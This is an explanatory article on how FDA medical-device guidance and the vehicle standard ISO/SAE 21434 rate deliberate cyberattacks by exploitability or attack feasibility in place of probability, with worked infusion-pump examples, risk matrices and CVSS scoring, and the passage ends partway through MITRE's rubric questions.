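# Rating deliberate attacks by exploitability instead of probability in medical devices and vehicles

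## How safety and security standards define risk

Before selling a product, makers of medical devices and vehicles have to judge the danger that it will fail and the danger that someone will attack it. Safety engineers estimate the probability that a failure will cause harm. For deliberate attacks, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale, replaces probability with exploitability, a rating of how easily someone could carry out the attack. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, makes the same substitution but calls the rating attack feasibility.

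A connected infusion pump delivers a drug, such as an opioid painkiller, into a patient's vein at a rate set over the hospital network. If a part wears down and the pump delivers too much, the patient may stop breathing. An intruder on the network could cause the same overdose by raising the rate, even if every part is sound. The manufacturer can estimate how often the part will fail by running pumps until they fail and counting the failures that hospitals report, but it has nothing comparable to count for intrusions. FDA's guidance to manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), states that neither historical data nor modelling can supply the likelihood of a cyber incident. The assessment therefore depends on how hard it would be for an intruder to change the rate.

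### Probability and severity

Device makers assess wear and other failures under ISO 14971, an international standard whose current edition is *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). The standard defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, and *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. In the pump, the hazard is the opioid. It threatens someone only in a *hazardous situation*, meaning circumstances that expose people to a hazard. Here, that means a patient is connected to the pump while it runs too fast. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be, from an hour's drowsiness to death. The standard defines *risk* as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm".

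Engineers commonly split the probability of harm into two factors, P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises and P2 is the probability that it leads to harm once it has arisen. QbDVision, a software vendor, illustrates the split with a gas leak (P1) and the explosion it may cause (P2).

In an invented example, wear makes the pump run too fast in one treatment out of 10,000, so P1 is 0.0001. One in 20 of those overdoses injures the patient, so P2 is 0.05. Multiplying the two gives a probability of injury of 0.000005 per treatment, or one in 200,000. A sturdier mechanism would lower P1, and a breathing monitor that alerts a nurse would lower P2.

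Deliberate attacks make it much harder to estimate P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, but have less effect on estimates of P2, the probability that the situation leads to harm. An overdose is about as dangerous whether an attacker or a worn part causes it, although an attacker can choose a larger overdose than wear would produce. When the cause is an attack, the manufacturer has no figure to use for P1.

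The split comes from Annex C of ISO 14971, which is informative and creates no requirement. In *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), a thread on a forum for regulatory professionals, Dan O'Leary called the concept "pedagogical and not practical" and advised against ever using it. The dispute matters little for attacks, because a manufacturer who uses a single probability instead is missing the same information.

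*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has added its protections. The ISO standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for accepting risks but does not specify an acceptable level. A manufacturer therefore cannot determine from the standard alone whether one injury in 200,000 treatments is tolerable.

### The vocabulary of attack

Security engineers start from a *vulnerability*, which FDA defines as an exploitable weakness in a system, procedure, implementation or human behavior. On the pump, it might be a network connection that accepts new settings from any sender. A *threat* is any circumstance or event that could do damage, for instance through unauthorized access or denial of service, so the term is not limited to people with bad intentions.

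ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines an *attack path* as the set of deliberate actions that carries out a threat. In the pump example, the intruder would get onto the hospital network, find the pump, and send it a new rate. A defect is a weakness, but the standard counts it as a vulnerability only if it can be used as part of an attack path.

ISO/SAE define risk as the effect of uncertainty on a vehicle's cybersecurity, "expressed in terms of attack feasibility and impact". Impact is the vehicle term for severity, and the definition does not include probability. In FDA's similar account of security risk management, the manufacturer evaluates how an exploit would affect the device's safety and effectiveness, how exploitable the device is, and how severe the patient harm would be.

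| Assessment | How likely, or how easy | How bad |
|---|---|---|
| Device safety (ISO 14971) | Probability of harm | Severity of harm to people, property or the environment |
| Device security (FDA guidance) | Exploitability | Severity of patient harm |
| Vehicle security (ISO/SAE 21434) | Attack feasibility | Impact on road users |

The two device assessments overlap. ISO's process covers risks related to data and systems security, but FDA recommends a separate security assessment alongside the safety assessment, because the scope of possible harm and the factors to assess may differ. Some of the harm from attacks is indirect. In 2020, a ransomware attack forced a German hospital to divert patients, which delayed their care. FDA also wants the two assessments to inform each other, so that a protection against one danger does not create another. For example, a password prompt meant to stop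 intruders could prevent a nurse from using the pump in an emergency.

### Which rules bind

FDA's guidance is not binding. The edition of 3 February 2026, which replaced one from June 2025, uses "should" for recommendations, and a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code. Congress added the section in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that includes software, can connect to the internet, and has technical features that could be vulnerable to attack. The connected pump would meet this definition.

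The maker of a cyber device must give FDA a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale. It must also issue patches, supply a software bill of materials (an inventory of the device's software components), and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity.

That list does not include exploitability. The statute's closest provision is its rule on patches, which requires manufacturers to patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and critical ones that could cause "uncontrolled risks" as soon as possible. FDA's guidance defines an uncontrolled risk as an unacceptable residual risk of patient harm, and introduces exploitability as the factor to assess. A manufacturer could therefore rate attacks another way if FDA accepted that the device met the statute.

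For vehicles, the risk assessment itself is compulsory. In countries that apply *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a vehicle type needs cybersecurity approval from a national approval authority. The authority or a testing organisation, called a technical service, checks the maker's evidence. The authority must refuse approval if the maker has not performed an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the vehicle type, or has left out any of the threats that UNECE lists in an annex. Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of UNECE WP.29 R155 and ISO/SAE 21434*, count 32 threats on that list.

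UNECE defines risk as the potential that a threat will exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities and so cause harm, but it gives no formula for rating that potential. Carmakers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 for this, although the standard is voluntary and R155 mentions it only in a footnote, as one example of what an authority's assessors should know. Costantino and colleagues observe that the documents an engineer produces under the standard, including the risk values, can serve as evidence when the carmaker applies for R155 approval. According to the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, so they have to pass security requirements down to their suppliers.

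### The steps of a vehicle risk assessment

ISO/SAE 21434 uses a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), for which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) lists seven activities. The braking example used here to illustrate the activities comes from *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023).

1. In asset identification, engineers list what is worth protecting and what damage would follow if it lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability: if someone tampers with the messages that control the brakes, the car may brake fully at high speed and collide with another vehicle.
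2. Threat scenario identification names the possible cause of that loss, in this case forged messages to the brake controller on the car's internal network.
3. For the impact rating, engineers grade the damage to road users as severe, major, moderate or negligible, separately for safety, money, the operation of the vehicle and privacy.
4. Attack path analysis sets out the actions that would bring the threat about, and engineers can work down from the threat scenario or up from vulnerabilities they have already found.
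5. The attack feasibility rating grades each path as high, medium, low or very low, where "high" means that the attack takes little effort.
6. Risk value determination combines impact and feasibility into a whole number from 1, the lowest risk, to 5.
7. In the risk treatment decision, the maker chooses to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it with another party, or retain it.

The braking scenario is plausible. Costantino and colleagues cite the 2015 attack on a Jeep Cherokee, in which two researchers controlled the car remotely by injecting messages into its internal network.

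Engineers rate feasibility in the fifth step and use that rating in the sixth. Feasibility doesn't affect the impact rating, because engineers rate the impact of a crash, for example, before they consider how an attacker could cause it. They also have some freedom in how they rate feasibility, since ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't prescribe a method. An annex gives three example methods, one based on the effort an attack requires, one on metrics from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (a public scheme for scoring software vulnerabilities), and one on how remotely the attacker can work.

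Several attack paths often lead to the same threat scenario. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, the standard's example is to give the scenario the highest feasibility among them. If one path to the brakes is rated high and two others are rated low, the scenario is rated high, and its rating drops to low only if the easy path is closed. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) notes that a single threat scenario can also lead to more than one kind of damage. In that case, according to Abouelnaga and Jakobs's account of the standard, each damage scenario gets its own risk value.

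### Reading a risk matrix

Engineers can calculate the risk value with a formula or look it up in a risk matrix. A risk matrix is a grid with levels of impact along one side and levels of feasibility along the other, and each cell holds the risk value for that combination. A safety assessment can use the same kind of grid, with probability in place of feasibility.

*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) reports several cells from the example table in ISO/SAE 21434, including one that assigns a risk value of 3 to an attack with severe impact and low feasibility. The forged braking messages would fit this cell if the attack could kill but took a great deal of effort. If somebody then found a way to do it with little effort, the feasibility would become high and the risk value would rise to 5, although the crash would be no worse. A security control that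 makes the attack harder moves the value from 5 back towards 3 without making a successful attack any less deadly.

Major impact with medium feasibility also gives a 3, as does moderate impact with high feasibility. A difficult attack that could kill therefore gets the same value as an easy one that does moderate damage, and a manager who sees only the 3 cannot tell them apart. The values only rank risks, so a risk of 4 is not twice a risk of 2. Multiplying the pump's rate of one injury in 200,000 treatments by a million treatments a year gives five expected injuries a year, but a risk value of 3 does not allow this calculation.

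Neither R155 nor ISO/SAE 21434 specifies which risk values in the matrix require action, as Costantino and colleagues point out, so each carmaker sets its own threshold and the same component can end up with different levels of protection. For example, two carmakers could both give the same braking component a risk value of 3, but one could redesign it while the other recorded its reasons for retaining the risk.

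## Why attack probability is set aside, and what is lost

FDA abandoned attack probability in stages. In a webinar on its 2014 cybersecurity guidance, FDA told manufacturers that the controls a device needs depend partly on "the likelihood the vulnerability will be exploited". FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), which covers devices already in use, called the probability of an exploit "very difficult" to estimate in many cases but still listed "likelihood of exploit" among the things to evaluate. By 2026, FDA had concluded in its guidance on devices awaiting review that it is "not possible to assess and quantify the likelihood of an incident occurring" from historical data or modelling. FDA still refers manufacturers to the 2016 document for more on exploitability, so manufacturers work with both wordings.

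FDA's reasons also changed. In 2016 it cited the complexity of exploitation and the availability of exploits and exploit toolkits (ready-made attack software). These explain why probability is hard to estimate, but not why exploitability would be easier to rate, since rating exploitability also requires a manufacturer to judge how easy an attack is. In 2026 FDA's reason was that cybersecurity failures are difficult to predict because they can be intentional or unintentional. That doesn't justify setting probability aside either, since insurers estimate the probability of burglary, which is always intentional.

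The argument needs a premise about attackers that FDA does not spell out. With that premise added, it runs as follows:

1. Attackers choose their targets, and they change their methods when defenses change.
2. Past attacks on devices are few, and they do not represent future ones.
3. A manufacturer therefore cannot calculate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents or from a model.
4. It should instead rate how easily someone could exploit the device's vulnerabilities.

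### Attackers who choose and adapt

Terrorism researchers have examined the premise about attackers most closely. Analysts in that field often calculate risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports, the field still defines risk by these three factors.

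Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that the formula can misdirect spending on protecting US infrastructure. One problem is that the three factors depend on one another, a point Brown and Cox (2011) return to in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Suppose a badly configured hospital network exposes a pump for half of each year, and an attack would succeed 90% of the time in that half and 10% of the time in the other. An assessor who averages over the year puts the chance of success at 50%, but an intruder who probes the network first will wait for the exposed half and succeed 90% of the time.

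Brown and Cox also show that an attacker who knows a risk ranking can make it wrong. In their example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting strong defenses there, and the bottom two, as unlikely to work, and carries out the one in the middle. A different attacker, unsure of what will work, might choose whatever the experts ranked first, which would make even a random ranking correct. Both cases require the attacker to know the defender's ranking, so they apply less to a pump maker that keeps its risk assessment confidential.

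Their third example holds even if the assessment stays secret. An attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks, and both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Without defenses, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one target, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split it between the two, which cuts the deaths at either target to 200,000.

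A conventional analysis predicts attack B and recommends spending the whole budget on defending against it. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then chooses B. Otherwise the attacker tries A. Defending only against B then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget between the two saves an expected (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000. The table extends the calculation to the other cases Brown and Cox describe, using their figures.

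| What the attacker can find out in advance | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Expected deaths, whole budget on B | Expected deaths, split budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether either would work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender does not know which row applies, so no single attack probability is correct. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the plan with the smallest expected loss in its worst case. That is the split budget, whose worst case is 144,000 deaths, compared with 342,000 for defending only B. The method still uses probabilities throughout, but it does not require a single probability for what the attacker will do.

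Defenders of probabilistic methods do not accept that attackers are a special case. Ezell and colleagues, to whom Brown and Cox were replying, held that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether the event is an attack, an earthquake or a machine failure. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) keeps an estimate of threat likelihood but allows for attackers who shift their preferences when a defender strengthens a target.

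The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, took a position between the two in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Its committee reviewed the department's computer model of the risk from the deliberate release of 28 biological agents. The department had asked experts for the probability of each decision a terrorist might make and treated those decisions as random events. The committee objected that the analysis should calculate the probability of an attacker's choice, instead of taking it as an input, by modeling what attackers want and what they can see of the defenses. It proposed three ways to do this, one based on game theory.

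This supports FDA's premise that attackers adapt, but not its conclusion that modelling cannot supply a likelihood. The committee wrote that probability theory is suited to the task and that no alternative is needed. It sided with FDA only in recommending that the model drop its first stage, an estimate of how often a terrorist group would start an attack. The committee called that stage a "distracting embellishment".

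A later committee was more doubtful about putting numbers on risk. In the National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011), a report on US nuclear weapons sites, it found no comprehensive analytical basis for defining a creative adversary's strategies or their probabilities, and it advised against trying to quantify security risk more precisely.

### What past incidents can tell

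The case against relying on past attacks predates connected medical devices. In the 1970s, Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study of reactor accidents that established probabilistic risk assessment. Others soon proposed applying the method to theft and sabotage at nuclear plants. *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, by Durán, Wyss and colleagues, reports that Rasmussen rejected the idea because estimates of attack probability could not meet the statistical requirements.

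One requirement for adding up risks is that the scenarios be independent. A worn bearing in one pump has no effect on the software in another, so an engineer can add their risks of failure. But attackers compare their options, so better protection at one site can make an attack on another more likely. Durán and colleagues add that for rare, extreme attacks the uncertainty in the probability can span several orders of magnitude. Balicer writes in *Introduction to Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that a quantitative assessment would need, among other things, data or informed judgments about what terrorists intend and how often each kind of attack occurs.

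Even a real attack may be of little help in forecasting later ones. The National Research Council's 2008 committee believed that a first bioterrorist attack would change every assumption in the department's model, so the earlier analysis would no longer apply. Similarly, if someone published a working method for changing the pump's rate, the years without incident would be of little help in predicting what would happen the following month.

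These authors all had rare and catastrophic attacks in mind. Hospitals face those, but also criminals who attack many organizations for money, and such attacks are common enough to count. FDA itself writes that threats to the healthcare sector have become more frequent. Researchers also publish statistical forecasts of which software vulnerabilities attackers will soon exploit. But the pump maker lacks a usable record of attacks on its own model over the years the pump will be in service.

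In *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, Wyss (2022) argues against basing security decisions on attack probability, but accepts that an analyst can always estimate one. Bayesian methods express a person's current understanding as a number, which is very uncertain for rare events that depend on human choices. Wyss thinks such estimates may help in broad comparisons, such as between safety and security risks, but are less likely to help in choosing between similar attacks. FDA's 2016 description of estimating attack probability as "very difficult" therefore fits the evidence better than its 2026 description of it as "not possible".

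### What exploitability leaves out

The annual rate of harmful attacks on a device has three parts:

attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that a success causes harm

Exploitability mainly concerns how likely an attempt is to succeed. It also somewhat affects the number of attempts, because more people can carry out an easy attack, and Durán and colleagues describe attackers as weighing difficulty when they choose between plans. But many easy attacks never happen because nobody has a reason to attempt them.

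Suppose, using invented figures, that anyone at the bedside can change the pump's rate through an unprotected service port, and that 90% of attempts would succeed. Hardly anyone wants to do this, so there are only 0.001 attempts a year across all the hospitals that use the pump. A criminal gang could instead break in through a hospital's network and disable the pumps until the hospital pays. This is harder and succeeds only 10% of the time, but the money attracts 0.5 attempts a year.

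The bedside attack succeeds 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 times a year, or about once in 1,100 years. The network attack succeeds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. The harder attack therefore succeeds about 56 times as often as the easier one, but an exploitability rating would rank the easier one first.

A bedside attempt is nine times as likely to succeed as a network attempt, so ranking by ease gives the right order as long as the network attack is tried less than nine times as often. In the example, it is tried 500 times as often, so the ranking is reversed. If attempt rates vary by several orders of magnitude, such reversals could be common. That variation also makes them hard to detect, because the manufacturer would need to know the attempt rates to see that its ranking was wrong.

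An exploitability rating mainly leaves out motive. According to Wyss, an attack requires a person or group that exists during the period in question and wants something the attack would achieve. They must also find a vulnerability, obtain the tools and skills to use it, accept the cost and the chance of failure, and prefer this target to every other opportunity they know of. The rating covers the vulnerability, the tools and the skills. In its 2016 guidance, FDA separately advises manufacturers to analyze "threat sources", but the example scoring system it describes has no factor for whether anyone would want to carry out the attack.

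Severity can partly stand in for motive when the attacker wants to do damage. Durán and colleagues treat high-consequence attacks as more attractive to attackers, which is reasonable for sabotage at a nuclear plant. It is less reasonable for the pump, because the gang wants a ransom and gains nothing from a patient's death. The severity of patient harm may therefore not match how attractive an attack is.

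Leaving out the probability of an attempted attack also hides the value of deterrence, which has no equivalent for parts that wear out. If a hospital keeps spare pumps that do not need the network, it has less reason to pay a ransom, and gangs have less reason to attack it. The rating does not improve, however, because the connected pumps are as exploitable as before. Brown and Cox make a similar point about terrorism, where a defender may be able to reduce the threat by revealing credible information about its countermeasures.

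The manufacturer also loses any estimate of how large a risk is. The department's bioterrorism model reported only relative risks, and the National Research Council's 2008 committee objected that decision makers need some idea of how large the probabilities are, even if nobody can state them precisely. Exploitability ratings, like the risk values in a vehicle matrix, only give a ranking, so a manufacturer cannot use them to judge whether the money for security fixes would prevent more injuries if it went to a sturdier pump mechanism.

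### Designing for attackers who have not yet appeared

The main reply to the example is that its attempt rates describe today's attackers, while a pump design has to stay secure for as long as hospitals use the pump. A dismissed employee with a grudge, or a video showing how to use the service port, could raise attempts at the bedside from 0.001 to 0.5 a year. The bedside attack would then succeed 0.45 times a year, nine times as often as the network attack, even though the pump had not changed. A manufacturer that had left the port open because nobody was using it would have to fix every pump already in service.

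Wyss, Durán and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, built a method on this reply. A risk figure based on attack probability can change overnight if a new group forms or an existing one changes its aims. The difficulty of an attack is a property of the target, and it changes more slowly and predictably. They therefore describe each attack by its scenario, difficulty and consequences, using difficulty where a safety engineer would use probability. Difficulty and consequences are also the two things a defender can control. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* makes the same substitution for community water systems.

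However, FDA expects a vulnerability to become easier to exploit as a device ages, and warns that if a penetration tester (someone hired to attack the device as a test) can exploit it, attackers will become more able to do so. The manufacturer can at least foresee that exploitation will get easier, whereas it cannot foresee whether the number of people who want to attack will rise or fall.

The reply is strongest for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether a pump should have an open service port, and weaker for short-term ones. A manufacturer with ten vulnerabilities to patch this month needs to know which ones attackers are using now, and can consider the next decade's attackers later. Wyss accepts that even a rough verbal estimate of attack probability is useful when a defender has intelligence about a specific target and must act quickly.

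FDA also gives some weight to evidence of attempted attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, so each entry shows that at least one attacker had both the means and a reason to exploit that vulnerability. FDA wants manufacturers to design all of these vulnerabilities out of their devices.

### Setting the probability to one

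When device makers have no data on the probability of harm, they conventionally use a reasonable worst-case estimate or set the probability to one, as if the harm were certain. FDA accepted both approaches in 2016 but suggested that manufacturers use a vulnerability scoring system instead.

The effect on the ranking depends on which probability the manufacturer sets to one. The table shows two of these choices for the attacks on the pump, assuming one successful attack in 20 injures a patient.

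| | Bedside port | Hospital network |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a success causes harm | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Harmful attacks per year, using all three estimates | 0.000045 | 0.0025 |
| Harmful attacks per year, assuming one attempt a year | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Probability of harm set to one | 1 | 1 |

If the manufacturer assumes one attempt a year, the bedside attack moves ahead of the network attack, the same order an exploitability rating would give. Rating exploitability alone therefore amounts to assuming that every attack is equally likely to be tried.

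If analysts set the whole probability of harm to one, as conventional practice allows, only severity can separate the attacks, and every attack that could kill gets the same rating. A password on the service port might cut the chance of success from 90% to 1%, but the assigned probability would stay at one. The manufacturer could lower the rating only by making the harm less severe, for example by limiting how fast the pump can run. Any potentially fatal attack, however improbable, would also rank above a fatal mechanical failure.

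*Risk Informed Investment Decisions for Bioterrorist Threats* (Guzman, 2012), a student paper with invented figures, shows that such a default can change which attack scenario has the highest risk. Of the 180 scenarios, the highest-risk one involved Agent 1 when Guzman estimated a separate probability for each adversary and each biological agent, but Agent 4 when Guzman treated all adversaries as equally likely and all agents as equally likely. Guzman used the separate estimates to decide which medicine to stockpile for the coming year, and the equal ones to decide which technology to develop over a longer period, when current knowledge of the threat might no longer apply.

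Nuclear security analysts often assume that an attack will occur and ask only whether it would succeed. Durán and colleagues object that the results are hard to use for comparing investments. The analysts test a site against a group of attackers with a specified size, weapons and tools. If the site can barely stop that group, one more person or a better tool can change the result completely. If the site is far stronger or weaker than it needs to be, even a large change in the group hardly affects the result. Durán and colleagues prefer to ask how capable attackers would have to be to succeed, and to compare sites on that scale of difficulty.

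FDA's 2026 guidance keeps a version of the worst-case assumption but applies it to exploitability. Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can assume the worst about how exploitable a vulnerability is and add suitable controls, or justify a lower rating that will hold throughout the device's life. FDA also regards hospital networks as inherently hostile. It advises manufacturers to assume that an adversary already controls the network and can alter, drop or replay messages, which treats one step of many attacks as certain. A pump maker that follows this advice can't count the difficulty of breaking into the hospital network as protection, so the pump itself has to reject the forged rate.

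## How FDA's exploitability rating works

A forged infusion rate that reaches a pump over the hospital network illustrates FDA's procedure from start to finish. The steps come from FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use. The 2026 guidance on devices awaiting review adds stricter assumptions and defines exploitability as "the feasibility or ease and technical means by which the vulnerability can be exploited". FDA adapted this definition from the specification of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10.

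### From a threat to a verdict

The manufacturer starts with a threat model, which describes the device and everything it connects to, where an attacker could get in, and what would stop them. FDA wants it to cover the supply chain, manufacturing, maintenance and disposal as well as everyday use, and to state its assumptions. The pump's threat model would include an intruder on the network who sends the pump a new rate.

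The manufacturer then rates exploitability, or how easily someone could carry out the attack. FDA suggests using a scoring tool such as CVSS, whose scores correspond to high, medium and low. An attacker needs little effort to send a message to a pump that never checks the sender, so exploitability is high.

FDA offers five levels for the severity of patient harm, taken from an earlier edition of ISO 14971. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

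| Severity | Meaning | Example on the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort | A false alarm wakes the patient |
| Minor | Temporary injury that needs no professional treatment | Drowsiness that wears off |
| Serious | Injury that needs professional treatment | Slow breathing that a nurse reverses with an antidote |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury | Brain damage from lack of oxygen |
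| Catastrophic | Death | The patient stops breathing and dies |

Only injury to patients counts on this scale. FDA recommends protecting medical records too, but does not treat their theft as patient harm.

The forged rate could kill, so its severity is catastrophic. The manufacturer looks up the two ratings in a matrix, which gives one of two verdicts: the risk is *controlled*, meaning acceptable, or *uncontrolled*. FDA prints an example matrix but leaves each manufacturer to establish its own process. The pump maker might use this invented one:

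| Exploitability | Negligible | Minor | Serious | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Controlled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled |
| Medium | Controlled | Controlled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled |
| Low | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |

The risk from the forged rate is uncontrolled. FDA accepts that some cases will be less clear, but it wants every risk judged either controlled or uncontrolled.

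Suppose the manufacturer now adds two controls and rates the threat again. The pump rejects any rate that lacks a valid cryptographic signature from the hospital's server, and a nurse has to press a button on the pump before an increase takes effect. FDA recommends such a physical signal where an unauthenticated command could cause harm. An intruder would have to steal the signing key and get a nurse to approve the change. Exploitability falls to low, and the risk becomes controlled even though severity stays catastrophic.

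Limiting the pump's top rate would reduce severity instead. If the worst possible overdose needed treatment but did not threaten life, severity would fall to "serious." This would not change the verdict for the unprotected pump, because its exploitability would still be high.

A more cautious manufacturer could mark the combination of low exploitability and catastrophic harm as uncontrolled. The risk from the pump with the signature and the button would then be uncontrolled, and the manufacturer would have to limit the rate as well. FDA advises against controls that add more risk than the original vulnerability.

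For a device already on sale, the verdict determines what the manufacturer has to do next. If the risk is controlled, a fix is normally a routine update, which the manufacturer generally need not report. If it is uncontrolled, the manufacturer must report it to FDA, although FDA does not intend to enforce this duty when four conditions hold:

- Nobody knows of a death or serious adverse event linked to the vulnerability.
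- Within 30 days of learning of it, the manufacturer tells customers, identifies interim protections and draws up a plan for a fix.
- Within 60 days, the manufacturer distributes a fix that it has validated.
- The manufacturer actively participates in an organization through which companies share information about vulnerabilities.

A manufacturer therefore has something to gain from a controlled verdict, and it is the manufacturer that does the rating.

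### FDA's worked cases

In two of FDA's examples, someone discovers that a device has an open communication port it does not use. One device has a design feature that stops anyone from remotely installing unauthorized firmware (built-in software). An attacker would need physical access, and the manufacturer judges the remaining risk acceptable. Nothing in the other device stops an attacker from installing firmware that could compromise its safety. Its risk is uncontrolled, even though nobody has reported an injury.

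Both manufacturers respond by closing the port. This is a routine update for the protected device, but the manufacturer of the unprotected one has to warn customers within 30 days and deliver the fix within 60. FDA gives no severity level for either device, but the protective feature only makes malicious firmware harder to install and does not change what the firmware could do to a patient. The verdicts therefore appear to differ only because of exploitability.

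How much a physical access requirement protects a device depends on where the device is. A machine in a locked laboratory is hard to reach, but visitors can reach a pump beside a hospital bed. The example does not include the device's location, so it is unclear whether the pump's bedside service port would pass.

In another example, a researcher tells a manufacturer that an unauthorized person could reprogram its implant, such as a pacemaker or defibrillator, using a hardcoded password (one written into the software). Reprogramming it could cause permanent impairment, a life-threatening injury or death, so the harm falls in the top two severity levels. The manufacturer knows of no actual attack and rates exploitability as moderate. This is the only FDA example that gives an exploitability level. The risk is still uncontrolled, and the manufacturer distributes an emergency patch within 60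 days. It also reports to FDA because it does not participate in an information-sharing organization.

A manufacturer can rate the risk from an easy attack as controlled, the better of the two ratings. In one of the examples, a researcher publishes attack code for a four-year-old vulnerability in the database software of a laboratory analyzer. An intruder could use the code to read patients' records but not to change them. The manufacturer rates the risk of patient harm as controlled because the attack can't alter test results.

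FDA also gives an example in which a manufacturer changes a risk rating from uncontrolled to controlled before it changes the device. The manufacturer finds a vulnerability that could stop the device from performing properly, but has no patch ready. Within 30 days it tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks, then rates the risk again and finds it controlled. FDA calls a safeguard like this, which the user applies outside the device, a *compensating control*. The manufacturer does not consider disconnection a workable long-term solution, so it still distributes a patch within 60 days.

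### What the CVSS factors measure

FDA's 2016 guidance lists 11 factors from CVSS 3.0 that a manufacturer can use to assess exploitability. The right-hand column shows the values an analyst might choose for the forged rate on the unprotected pump.

| Factor | What the analyst decides | Forged rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to get | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special circumstances | Low |
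| Privileges required | What level of access the attacker must already have | None |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None |
| Scope | Whether the attack affects more than the vulnerable component | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality impact | How much the attacker can read | None |
| Integrity impact | How much the attacker can alter | High |
| Availability impact | How much the attacker can block | None |
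| Exploit code maturity | Whether working attack code exists | Unproven |
| Remediation level | Whether a fix exists | Unavailable |
| Report confidence | How certain it is that the vulnerability is real | Confirmed |

Scope and the three impact factors describe what a successful attack does, not how easy the attack is. If a manufacturer uses the full CVSS score as its exploitability rating and then rates severity separately, it counts the consequences twice.

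FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* lists scores that show how large the effect can be. In all three ratings below, the attacker has to touch the device but needs no existing access, special circumstances or help from anyone else.

| Impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability | Scope | Full CVSS score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low on confidentiality, none on the others | Unchanged | 2.4 | Low |
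| High on all three | Unchanged | 6.8 | Medium |
| High on all three | Changed | 7.6 | High |

The attacks are equally easy by CVSS's measures, but their full scores would put them in three different rows of the pump maker's matrix.

Using the full score can also make a dangerous attack look harder to carry out than it is. With the first eight choices in the pump table, the CVSS formula gives the forged rate a score of 7.5 (high). An analyst who thought of the rate as just one altered setting might choose a low integrity impact, which would lower the score to 5.3 (medium) even though the attack would be just as easy and deadly. The confidentiality factor also lets the theft of records raise the exploitability rating, although FDA does not count such theft as patient harm.

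FDA advises manufacturers to consider carefully how they weight the factors, so they could drop the ones about consequences. An appendix to the guidance has a shorter list for exploitability: how remotely an attacker can work, attack complexity, privileges, user actions, exploit code maturity and report confidence. None of these measures consequences, so this list fits the 2026 definition of exploitability better than the list of 11 factors does.

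### MITRE's questions for medical devices

CVSS comes from enterprise IT, and nothing in it prompts an analyst to think about drug doses. MITRE, a non-profit organization that does research for the US government, wrote a supplement for medical devices under contract to FDA. Coley and Chase (2019), in *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*, replace each choice in CVSS with a series of questions. For the attack vector, the analyst works through these:

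1. Can the attacker use a network or communication protocol? If not, go to question 5.
2. Does the connection use internet protocols such as TCP/IP? If so, the value is "network", which scores highest.
3. If not, is it wireless? If it is wired, the value is "adjacent".
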